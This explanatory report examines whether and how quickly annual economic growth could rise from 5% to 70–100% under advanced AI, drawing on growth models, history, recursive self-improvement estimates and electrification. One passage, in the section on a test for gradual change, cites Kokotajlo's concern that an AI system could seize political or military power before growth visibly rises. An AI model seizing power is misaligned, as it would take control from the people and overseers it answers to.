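# How long would a rise from 5% to 70–100% annual economic growth take?

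## What would a rise from 5% to 70–100% annual growth involve?

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the goods and services an economy produces. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, a pace that doubles it in a little over two decades. Some economists and AI researchers think that if AI could do most human work, with robots handling the physical tasks, the economy could eventually double every year or so. This report examines a scenario in which growth rises from 5% a year to that rate in about a decade.

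### Output, productivity and technology

The usual measure of what a country produces is gross domestic product (GDP). In *Phil Trammell on economic growth under transformative AI*, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell explains it as the quantity of each final good and service sold in a year times its price, all added up. If barbers give the same number of haircuts but charge twice as much, GDP rises even though nobody gets more haircuts. Real GDP removes that effect by valuing both years' haircuts at the same prices. Gross world product is the same sum for the whole planet. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, also writes gross world product as the number of people times their average income, so it can double if either the population or average income doubles.

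Real GDP growth becomes harder to measure as it gets faster. Trammell remarks in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that real GDP is "not a quantity", because new goods keep arriving. A smartphone had no price in 1980, so nobody can value today's phones at 1980 prices. Statisticians instead compare neighbouring years and chain the comparisons together, which works tolerably when most of this year's goods also existed last year. In an economy that doubled annually, much of the output might have had no price the year before, and the measured growth rate would depend heavily on the statisticians' conventions.

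Output rises because people work more, because they have more machines and buildings to work with (economists call these capital), or because they get more out of both. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In the standard formula,

output = A × capital^a × labour^b,

A is total factor productivity, and the exponents a and b measure how strongly output responds to each input. In *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, told Patel that the exponents are roughly 0.3 for capital and 0.6 for labour. With those numbers, doubling all machines and buildings raises output by only 23% if the workforce stays the same. Doubling the workforce as well raises it by 87%. Much of the case for very fast growth comes from this gap, because AI and robots are capital that could also do the job of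 labour, and factories can make more of them.

Potential output is what an economy could produce if it fully used the available technology. Actual output is always lower because some of that technology is not yet in use. Mills that still ran on steam engines in 1900, when they could have switched to electric motors, contributed to this gap. AI could therefore raise potential output very quickly while measured growth barely changed.

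Some inventions also matter far more for growth than others. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, contrast the light bulb with general-purpose technologies, which spread across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth while people were installing it. After that, output per hour stayed higher, but its growth returned to its earlier rate.

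The difference between a higher level of GDP and a higher growth rate causes much confusion in forecasts about AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Goldman Sachs as expecting widespread adoption to raise annual world GDP by a total of 7% over ten years. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) reports that the investment firm ARK Invest thinks growth of 7% a year is plausible. Growth at ARK's rate would double the economy in a decade, whereas Goldman's forecast would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth for ten years and nothing after that.

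A calculation by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (in Cunningham 2025, *Forecasts of AI growth extended*) has the same structure as Goldman's. If AI makes knowledge workers 30% more productive, and their work accounts for 60% of value added, total output rises by 18%. Spread over ten years, that adds about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth. Growth stays high afterwards only if AI keeps improving or speeds up invention. For that reason, one of their scenarios adds a further percentage point of lasting growth.

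### Growth rates and doubling times

At an annual growth rate g, written as a fraction, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth models often use a continuous rate instead, which treats output as compounding at every instant rather than once a year. The continuous rate is ln(1 + g), which is always smaller than g. The difference is small at low growth rates (5% a year is a continuous rate of 0.049) but large at high ones. A continuous rate of 0.53 means that the economy grows by 70% a year, so reading it as 53% a year understates growth by about a quarter.

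| Annual growth rate | Continuous rate | Doubling time | Size after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 35 years | 1.2 times |
| 3% | 0.030 | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 5% | 0.049 | 14 years | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 0.26 | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 70% | 0.53 | 1.3 years | 202 times |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 year | 1,024 times |

Davidson sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year, about ten times the recent world rate. He illustrates this pace with electrification, which took Britain and the United States from about 1880 to 1950. If everything happened ten times as fast, it would take seven years. At 100% growth, the economy would grow as much in one year as it does in about 23 years at 3%, so by the same reasoning electrification would take three years.

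The scenario's starting point of 5% a year is already above average world growth, though estimates of that average vary somewhat with the years and dataset. Davidson puts it at about 3% since 1900. A commenter under *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* calculates 2.65% for 2015–2022 from World Bank data. David Roodman, writing for the foundation Open Philanthropy, notes that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Rich countries are further from 5%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) discusses work by the economist Charles Jones, who finds that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year on average for 150 years, through the arrival of electric light, the combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. None of those technologies kept US growth at 5% for long.

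### Two paths from 5% to 100%

If annual growth rises from 5% to 100% in ten years, the economy's final size depends on how growth rises along the way. In one case, the growth rate rises by a constant factor, so each year's rate is about 1.4 times the previous year's. In the other, it rises by about 10.6 percentage points each year. Output before the first year is 1 in both cases.

| Year | Growth, constant factor | Output at year's end | Growth, equal steps | Output at year's end |
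|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.05 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 2 | 7% | 1.12 | 16% | 1.21 |
| 3 | 10% | 1.23 | 26% | 1.53 |
| 4 | 14% | 1.40 | 37% | 2.09 |
| 5 | 19% | 1.66 | 47% | 3.08 |
| 6 | 26% | 2.10 | 58% | 4.86 |
| 7 | 37% | 2.88 | 68% | 8.18 |
| 8 | 51% | 4.36 | 79% | 14.6 |
| 9 | 72% | 7.49 | 89% | 27.7 |
| 10 | 100% | 15.0 | 100% | 55.4 |

With the same two endpoints and the same decade, the economy ends up either 15 or 55 times larger, depending on the path growth takes. (If growth rises by a constant factor and stops at 70%, the economy ends up about nine times larger.) In both of the first two cases, the last three years account for about 87% of the increase, and the final year alone for slightly more than half.

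If the growth rate rises by a constant factor each year, the first five years look almost ordinary. Output grows 66% in that time, roughly what ten years at a steady 5% would give. The first doubling takes nearly six years, the second takes two, and the third a little over one. Roodman calls this super-exponential growth, because the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger, whereas in exponential growth it stays constant. In the fifth year, it would be hard to tell from the output figures alone whether growth would keep rising to 100% or level off at 20%.

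If the growth rate rises in equal steps, the first year is the hardest, because the rate has to triple from 5% to 16%. If it rises by a constant factor, the early increases are small, but the rate has to go from 72% to 100% between year 9 and year 10. The equal steps look unrealistic if the main obstacle is getting started (persuading firms to reorganise, building the first robot factories), while the end of the constant-factor path looks doubtful if the main obstacle is an input that gets scarcer as the economy grows.

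### Levels before rates

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first deciding how much richer you think people will be in, say, 15 years, and then working out the growth rate that would get them there. They expect that most people would arrive at much lower rates this way than if asked for a rate directly. Being twice as rich in 15 years sounds like a lot, but it takes only 4.7% growth a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. They add that US growth, now about 2% a year, won't jump to a new rate overnight, and if it is slow in the early years, it has to be faster later to reach the same level.

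In this scenario, their question is whether the world could be producing 15 or even 55 times as much in ten years. At 3% annual growth, those increases would take about 92 and 136 years. "Growth reaches 100%" is much easier to accept without thinking than "a century or so of growth by the middle of the 2030s", though the two describe much the same thing.

The exercise tests whether people understand their own forecasts, but it can't show that a forecast is wrong. Moll and Imas acknowledge that nothing in standard growth theory confines growth to single digits, and that a textbook model with innocent-looking parameters will produce explosive growth. They question whether the model's assumptions hold in practice. Intuitions about levels also have a poor record over the long run. Davidson imagines economists a thousand years ago, used to an economy that grew very slowly, and doubts that they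 could have pictured one that doubles every 30 years.

Moll and Imas consider annual growth of 4–5%, which they call massive, a reasonable baseline for advanced economies with AI over the next 10 to 15 years. The scenario starts at 5%, the top of that range.

### Where the figures come from

No named economist or AI researcher seems to have predicted the full rise from 5% to 70–100% annual growth in about a decade. The scenario combines separate estimates.

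The nearest match is a remark by the AI researcher Mohammad Bavarian, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022), that he could see US growth going from 2–3% to more than 20% in ten years. That is still far below 70%. Tyler Cowen, the economist who quoted him, didn't believe it. He pointed out that the fifty years after 1870 produced an entirely different world, with electricity, consumer goods and fast travel, yet he knew of no extreme GDP figures from that period.

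The top of the range comes from estimates of how fast a fully automated economy could grow. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) says such an economy could double its output roughly every year, and he repeats the figure in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*. He bases it on how fast existing factories and machines could make more of themselves if all output went back into building them, which he calls the Von Neumann growth rate in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. This is a ceiling for an economy where machines already do all the work, so the estimate does not start from 5% growth.

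Other forecasts cover parts of this rise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year and beyond, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* turns this into a path with 15% growth in 2027 and 30% from 2028. Korinek and Suh, in Cunningham's collection, put growth at 18% a year after two decades of gradual automation. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, whom Moll and Imas quote, advises people to expect doublings in the 2030s. By contrast, when the AI safety researchers Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over how abruptly AI would change the world, Yudkowsky mainly expected that "growth stays at 5%/year" until AI kills everyone.

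### Three durations

"A decade" can mean at least three things in these forecasts: the wait until AI is capable enough, the further wait until growth starts to rise, and the time the rise itself takes. People who seem to disagree about one of these periods are often disagreeing about another.

Erdil and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu expect a long wait for the technology, but that is compatible with a very short rise in growth. Asked when AI would be able to do literally everything that a remote worker does, Erdil said around 2045 and Besiroglu said somewhat sooner, which made them sceptics by San Francisco standards. They also expect the economy to double every year afterwards.

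In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson modeled how long it might take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to AI that could automate all of them. The model's median was three years. This is an estimate of how fast AI's abilities would improve, although it is sometimes taken for a forecast of how fast growth will accelerate. Most firms might not have adopted the technology by the end of those three years.

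Once capable AI exists, people still have to do other work before growth speeds up. Erdil's illustration is Edison, who had a working light bulb around 1880, when homes in his country had no electricity. People had to build power stations and run lines before the bulb was useful. Economists call the time between a technology becoming available and its use in production an adoption lag. During this lag, potential output rises further above actual output, and measured growth changes little.

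The length of the rise is the time growth takes to go from 5% to 70–100%, which the two tables above describe. Bavarian's ten years began on the day he wrote, so all three durations had to fit within them. Moll and Imas also count from the date of writing when they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

They have bet money on a version of it, namely that real US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. If US income per person began to follow the constant-factor path in 2027, growth would reach 19% in 2031 and they would lose. If the climb began in 2030, growth would be just under 14% in 2033 and they would win, although the economy would be doubling annually six years later.

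## Has growth ever sped up this quickly, and why did it speed up?

World growth has never risen from 5% to anything near 70%, but it has sped up enormously over the long run. World output took about a thousand years to double in the first millennium, but only fifteen years between 1960 and 1975. One explanation is a feedback loop in which a larger population came up with more ideas, which in turn made it possible to feed more people. The loop broke in about 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. Much of the case for explosive growth is that AI could restart it.

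### Growth modes and doubling times

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Nobody recorded output for nearly all of that time, so the older estimates come from population figures and the assumption that most people lived near subsistence. Hanson concluded that three periods of steady exponential growth describe the series well, each over a hundred times faster than the one before.

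| Growth mode | Doubling time | Year it began to dominate | Equivalent annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 0.0003% |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 0.08% |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 11.6% |

In Hanson's formula, a changeover can be quick or slow, depending on how much the new way of producing replaces the old one. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, so it took over fairly abruptly, though farming populations had by then been growing for several thousand years. The change from farming to industry has been much more gradual, because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming. In another version of the fit, Hanson needed an extra growth mode between farming and industry, dominant from 1730, in which the economy doubled every 58 years.

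Hanson's industrial figures look too high today. His formula put the midpoint of the changeover at about 2020, when growth should have been about 5.7% a year, the average of the two modes' continuous rates. The world was actually growing at about 3% around then. Hanson already knew that the formula predicted dates poorly. When he used only data up to 1900, it gave a midpoint of 2060 instead of 2020, and it underestimated how much output would grow in the twentieth century (22-fold, against an actual 37-fold).

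If the next growth mode is faster by a similar factor, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's scenario, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Annual growth would rise from 5% to 100% early in those six years. In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he allowed five years for the change and a doubling time of a month or less.

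By that estimate, a ten-year rise would be slow. But the estimate extrapolates from only two or three earlier transitions between growth modes (Hanson also counts the growth of animal brains as a mode). In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky accepts the extrapolation as a reasonable best guess but sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

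Paul Christiano sees a gradual acceleration in similar data. In *Hyperbolic growth*, he lists how long each doubling of world output took and guesses how long the next few will take.

| Doubling ends | Years taken | Average annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1570 | 600 | 0.12% |
| 1765 | 200 | 0.35% |
| 1860 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 1900 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1940 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1960 | 20 | 3.5% |
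| 1975 | 15 | 4.7% |
| 1995 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 2025 (projected) | 20 | 3.5% |
| 2035 (projected) | 10 | 7.2% |
| 2040 (projected) | 5 | 15% |
| 2042 (projected) | 2 | 41% |
| 2043 (projected) | 1 | 100% |

The projected dates are only illustrative, since Christiano had little idea whether the sequence would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. Whenever it starts, his sequence takes 15 to 20 years to go from 5% to 100% growth. The ten-year scenario is therefore faster than Christiano guessed, even though he expects acceleration. It is also far faster than anything in the upper part of the table, where the rise from 0.35% to 3.5% took about two centuries.

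Growth has slowed since the 1970s, as Christiano acknowledges. A commenter under his post noted that the world economy grew by about 6% in 1965 but only about 3.5% after it had doubled three more times, whereas growth had previously always been faster after three doublings. Growth may therefore have peaked. Christiano answers that projecting forty years of slowing growth into the indefinite future is at least as speculative as projecting the longer acceleration. The historical data can't settle this. Under Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, a commenter who had modelled the data himself called it "so bad" that elaborate mathematics might add little to a verbal argument.

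### A test for gradual change

Christiano has also proposed a test of how abruptly AI changes the economy. He calls the change slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. In a slow change, an eight-year doubling should similarly come before a two-year one.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled within a period four times as long. It found two. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, although it had never before doubled within four thousand years. Output also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, apparently without an earlier doubling within 24,000 years, though the records are sparse. The industrial revolution does not qualify, because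 growth had been building for long enough beforehand.

A ten-year rise from 5% to 100% also passes the test. If growth rises by a constant factor each year, output more than doubles over years 4 to 7, and the first one-year doubling begins in year 10. If growth rises in equal steps, output doubles in the first four years. The eight-year version of the test is harder to pass. The equal-steps path fails it because output doubles over years 4 and 5 but grows by only about 95% in the eight years before that, even if growth was already 5% before the rise began.

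The four-year test is lenient. A constant-factor rise would pass if it took five years but fail if it took four. Passing means that output would double over four years before it doubled in a single year, which would give people only a little warning.

Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author on the AI Impacts check, thinks output is the wrong thing to watch, because faster growth might come years after the AI abilities that cause it. He cares most about when people lose their chance to prevent a catastrophe from AI, which could happen before growth speeds up at all. An AI system, or a group of people using one, might take political or military power faster than anyone could rebuild the world's industry. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, and European powers ruled most of the Americas by 1700, before world growth had obviously sped up.

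The historical parallel is weaker than it looks because growth in parts of Europe was already unusual by then. Britain's population, for example, more than doubled between 1500 and 1700. Kokotajlo's objection holds against anyone who takes ordinary GDP figures as proof that AI has changed little, but output is still the right measure of how much the world produces.

### War production and catch-up growth

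The United States came closest to explosive growth during the Second World War. Its real GDP shrank in 1938 but grew by roughly 17–19% a year from 1941 to 1943. A large economy's growth rate can therefore rise by about 20 percentage points within a few years.

Much of that growth came from idle capacity. About one worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, and by 1944 almost everyone who wanted a job had one. Hiring the unemployed raised the number of people working by about a sixth. Factories that had stood half-empty in the Depression ran extra shifts, employees worked longer hours, and millions of women took paid jobs. A country can use up such reserves only once. Growth fell to about 8% in 1944. Output rose by roughly three-quarters from 1940 to 1944, less than one doubling, and shrank after the war.

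East Asian growth was slower but lasted much longer. Japan from the 1950s, then South Korea, Taiwan and China, grew by around 8–10% a year for decades, which doubles output every seven to nine years. Their firms could buy or copy machines and methods that richer countries had taken a century to develop, and farm workers moved into the new factories. Growth slowed as these economies caught up with the richest and most technologically advanced countries, because there was less left to copy.

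AI might invent things faster than firms could use them, in which case even frontier countries like the United States would be catching up with existing technology. East Asia's record suggests that human workers can then expand an economy by about 10% a year. Growing much faster would require machines to do the building. Catching up isn't automatic either. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, points out that most people live in countries where consumption is a fifth to a twentieth of the frontier level, or even a hundredth, although the technology to do better exists. He blames governance for much of the gap.

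### Three percentage points or a factor of ten

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), the full-length version of his argument, Davidson observes that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise, to 30%, has some precedent. In his review of the paper, Benjamin Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones) distrusts this ratio because it depends so heavily on the earlier growth rate. If growth used to be 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it used to be zero, the ratio is infinite, but that wouldn't make infinite growth plausible. In every case, growth has risen by about 3 percentage points, and nobody has ever seen it rise by 30. A rise from 5% to 100% would be an increase of 95 percentage points.

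Davidson replied by imagining two economists in 1600. One argues that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, so nobody should dismiss 3% out of hand. The other objects that growth has only ever risen by 0.3 points, and finds it absurd that an economy growing at 3% would double every 25 years. The first economist turned out to be right. Davidson concludes only that the strangeness of 30% growth is a poor reason to rule it out, not that the example proves such growth possible. He also suggests counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings, so that the ratio between later and earlier rates can't become arbitrarily large.

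Neither way of counting shows how fast the next rise would be. In the data Davidson uses, growth first exceeded 0.03% in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the third had been shorter by the same proportion, it would have taken about 40 years, and growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s. Something stopped the pattern, so anyone arguing that growth will rise tenfold again needs to explain what stopped it and whether AI would remove that obstacle.

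Jones also sees practical obstacles to 30% growth. Moving from horses to aeroplanes required airports, supply chains and new skills, and it made stables and coach drivers redundant. At 30% growth, equally large changes would follow within a few years, and pilots and aircraft owners would press governments to block them. Davidson answers that much growth could come without new kinds of infrastructure. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while average world income is about $10,000. Giving everyone the same goods and services within 18 years would require about 30% annual growth.

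That answer understates the difficulty, because providing houses, cars and private jets for eight billion people requires many building sites and factories. But old equipment matters less as growth gets faster. If the stock of machines doubled every year, half of it would be less than a year old even if nobody scrapped anything.

In *Big tech transitions are slow* (Roots of Progress, 2024), Jason Crawford argues from the history of engines that the transition to AI will take decades. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Engines took more than fifty years to become common in factories and about a hundred to reach ships and railways. Farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries after Newcomen's engine.

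The delays had ordinary causes. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, so it could not turn a wheel smoothly. It burned so much fuel that it paid only where energy was cheap, such as at coal mines. Steam engines never became light enough for most farm work, which had to wait for the internal combustion engine. For a time, railways even increased the number of horses, because horses still carried goods from the station to the door. Factories took about fifty years to reorganise around electric motors.

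Crawford expects a new era and doesn't think sustained double-digit growth is crazy. He notes that agriculture took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so AI spreading over decades would continue the trend. Some of the weaknesses he found in AI in 2024, such as little ability to plan, have since diminished. His historical point is less dated. Inventors spent much of the time improving the machine itself, and then fuels, vehicles and factories had to change around it. AI might shorten the first stage considerably by doing some of the research.

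### How ideas fed on population

For most of history, people lived close to subsistence. When farmers found a way to grow more food, more children survived, and the population grew until each person was roughly as poor as before. But a larger population also contained more people who might think of the next improvement, and everyone can use an idea such as crop rotation at once, unlike a plough. New ideas raised output again, and the cycle repeated with more people. David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, credits the economist Michael Kremer with applying this kind of explanation to very long population records in 1993, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee.

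Growth speeds up only if the extra people outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

new ideas per year = L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much progress extra research labour adds, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, L^λ / A^β.

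With a fixed number of researchers, this growth rate falls as technology improves. If the number of researchers instead rises in proportion to technology, the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β), which keeps rising as long as λ is larger than β. This case resembles the world before about 1880. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at λn/β, which resembles rich countries since then.

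Growth stopped speeding up because fertility fell, and after the 1880s higher output no longer led to more people. The number of researchers still grew, exponentially over the last 80 years, but income per person in the most advanced economies grew no faster than before. Davidson expects economic growth to slow if the population, and with it the number of researchers, grows more slowly this century. He considers stagnation highly plausible, as well as explosive growth.

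Even if the loop had not broken, the time it takes to raise children would have limited how fast the economy could grow. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* says that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years were not possible without radical changes in fertility. Children take about two decades to grow up, and better ideas do not change that.

Unlike people, AI systems don't have to be raised. If AI could replace people very effectively in both research and producing goods, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and more output. Davidson argues that growth should then accelerate again, because it did when the earlier loop was working. His argument depends on strong assumptions about how well AI can replace labour, but it doesn't require full automation before growth starts to rise. Karnofsky notes that, in most growth models, the rise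 starts earlier if automation is faster than it has been historically.

This theory is appealing because it explains both the long acceleration and its end with one mechanism. Benjamin Jones thinks growth may instead have stayed near zero until it jumped in the nineteenth century. Karnofsky thinks this would somewhat weaken the case for explosive growth but not defeat it, because the case also rests on standard growth models.

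### How long faster research takes to work

The same equation shows how quickly productivity growth responds. Each year, the growth rate of technology changes, in proportional terms, by

λ × (growth of research effort) − β × (growth of technology).

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 1 and β is 3. If research effort grows by 3% a year, technology grows by 1% a year and the two terms cancel out. Now suppose AI either makes effort grow by 30% a year from then on, or multiplies effort by ten overnight, after which it goes back to growing by 3% a year. All rates here are continuous.

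| Years after the change | Growth of technology if effort grows by 30% a year | Growth of technology after a single tenfold jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 3.0% |
| 15 | 9.1% | 2.3% |

Steady growth in research effort takes about seven years to have half its eventual effect, because effort has to accumulate before it makes much difference. The overnight jump has an immediate effect, which fades as ideas get harder to find. Faster growth in effort shortens the wait, but with these exponents, research effort would eventually have to grow eightfold every year for technology to double every year. Output could double every year with less growth in effort, since robots and factories can also multiply, but firms would still need time to put the new ideas to use.

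### Does AI research already feed on itself?

Such a loop could appear first in AI research, where better algorithms make AI models more capable and more capable models help find better algorithms. Cunningham and eight co-authors ask when this would make AI improve faster and faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. In their equation, A is algorithmic efficiency. If A triples, developers need a third as much computing power to train an equally capable model.

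They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. In past data, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency has gone with a gain of about 0.065 points on the index. They also assume that 1% more research effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency. The loop would therefore sustain itself only if each 0.065-point gain raised research effort by 1%, or about 15% per full point.

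Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in the index has recently raised engineers' productivity by about 9%. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In early 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, the top of the range in a survey of technical workers by the research group METR, each point raised productivity by about 4%.

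Small changes can reverse this comparison, though. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points brought a 19% gain. The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but one of the estimates the authors list is tenfold. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%. Two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

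Other evidence from 2026 shows researchers relying on AI much more. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. But a company can spend more on agents without making discoveries any faster. Comparing research decisions comes closer to measuring results. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

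A loop can also weaken as it runs. Researchers may run short of computing power for experiments, or AI may soon exhaust the easy improvements. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding more agents and computing power brings more repetition and waste, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential. Toby Ord adds that if each generation of AI takes a fixed time to build the next, improvement can be very fast but can't become infinite at a definite date. That would require the time per generation to shrink rapidly towards zero.

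Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*) do get an infinite result within six years in a simple simulation. They assume that AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Their model includes a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. The six years start once software research is fully automated, which no company has achieved, so the result doesn't conflict with Cunningham's estimate for today.

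Faster AI research does not necessarily lead to faster economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI might improve very quickly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but slowly at less well-defined work. Economic output would then rise much less than AI benchmark scores.

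The feedback loops that involve physical production seem more likely to sustain accelerating AI progress, but they are slower. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about 50% for better software alone, about 65% for improvements in chip technology, and about 80% for making more chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the loops beyond software would take five to 20 years, while a software loop might take a few months.

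## How long did electricity, computers and the internet take to raise productivity?

In the United States, nearly forty years passed between the first sale of electric power and a clear rise in productivity growth. Computers took about 44 years. The internet spread faster, but its effect on productivity is hard to separate from that of the computers it connected. Across the whole economy, annual productivity growth rose by only a percentage point or two, and the fastest growth lasted about a decade. Much of the delay arose because firms had designed their factories and offices around older technology.

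### Electricity and the factory

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and an electric motor probably first drove factory machinery a year later. The economic historian Paul David noted in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that by 1899 electric light had reached only 3% of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half. David wrote that people in 1900 could have seen dynamos (electric generators) "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

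*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the factories that the first electric motors had to fit into. A steam engine or water wheel turned a metal shaft that hung from the ceiling along the length of the building. Belts carried power from this shaft to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were running, and absorbed between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. One breakdown could stop a whole room or even the entire factory.

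At first, factory owners only replaced the steam engine with electric motors. In 1895, a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, had motors in its basement next to the old steam engines, and one motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but nothing on the factory floor had changed.

From the 1890s, some firms gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. They could then stop one department while the others kept working, and they typically burned 20–25% less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of a product's cost, so these savings cut total costs by less than 1%.

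The big gains came from putting a motor on every machine. This took five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest load. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against individual motors for all but the largest machines. But without the shafts, firms could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, install overhead cranes, and move one machine without disturbing the rest. In 1901, F. B. Crocker, a Columbia University professor, summarised manufacturers' reports that they often got 20–30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the shafts.

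Some manufacturers therefore knew about these gains almost twenty years before they appeared in national statistics. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay mainly to the cost of replacing factories that still worked. An owner could add motors to an old mill, but the full benefit required a new building, usually single-storey, where materials could move in a line from one machine to the next. Such buildings were also cheaper, because their walls no longer had to support heavy shafting. Electricity from regional utilities was relatively expensive until about 1914–17. Firms built the new plants in the 1920s, when electricity was cheaper and conditions for investment were good.

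The table below compares the spread of electric motors with productivity in US manufacturing. The growth rates come from figures by the economist John Kendrick, which Devine reproduces.

| Decade | Electric share of factory power at the end | Annual growth of output per hour | Change in output per unit of capital over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889–1899 | under 5% | 1.4% | −10% |
| 1899–1909 | 25% | 1.3% | −15% |
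| 1909–1919 | just over 50% | 1.1% | −18% |
| 1919–1929 | 78% | 5.6% | +52% |

Electric motors came to supply half of factory power without any increase in productivity growth. In the 1920s, output per hour grew about five times as fast as before. Output per unit of capital (buildings and machines), which had been falling for decades, rose by half. From 1929 to 1937, which included the worst of the Depression, growth in output per hour dropped back to about 2% a year.

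The labour market changed too. Industrial workers' real wages were 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, mostly because the First World War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe. Higher wages gave employers more reason to save labour and keep experienced staff. David and Wright think the 1920s were exceptional because the new factories and the new labour market arrived together.

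Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries in the 1920s, which David and Wright take as a sign of a common cause. The economist Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), also points to how widely productivity growth spread across the economy, but he credits America's tolerance for creative destruction, in which new firms and methods drive out old ones, more than any specific technology.

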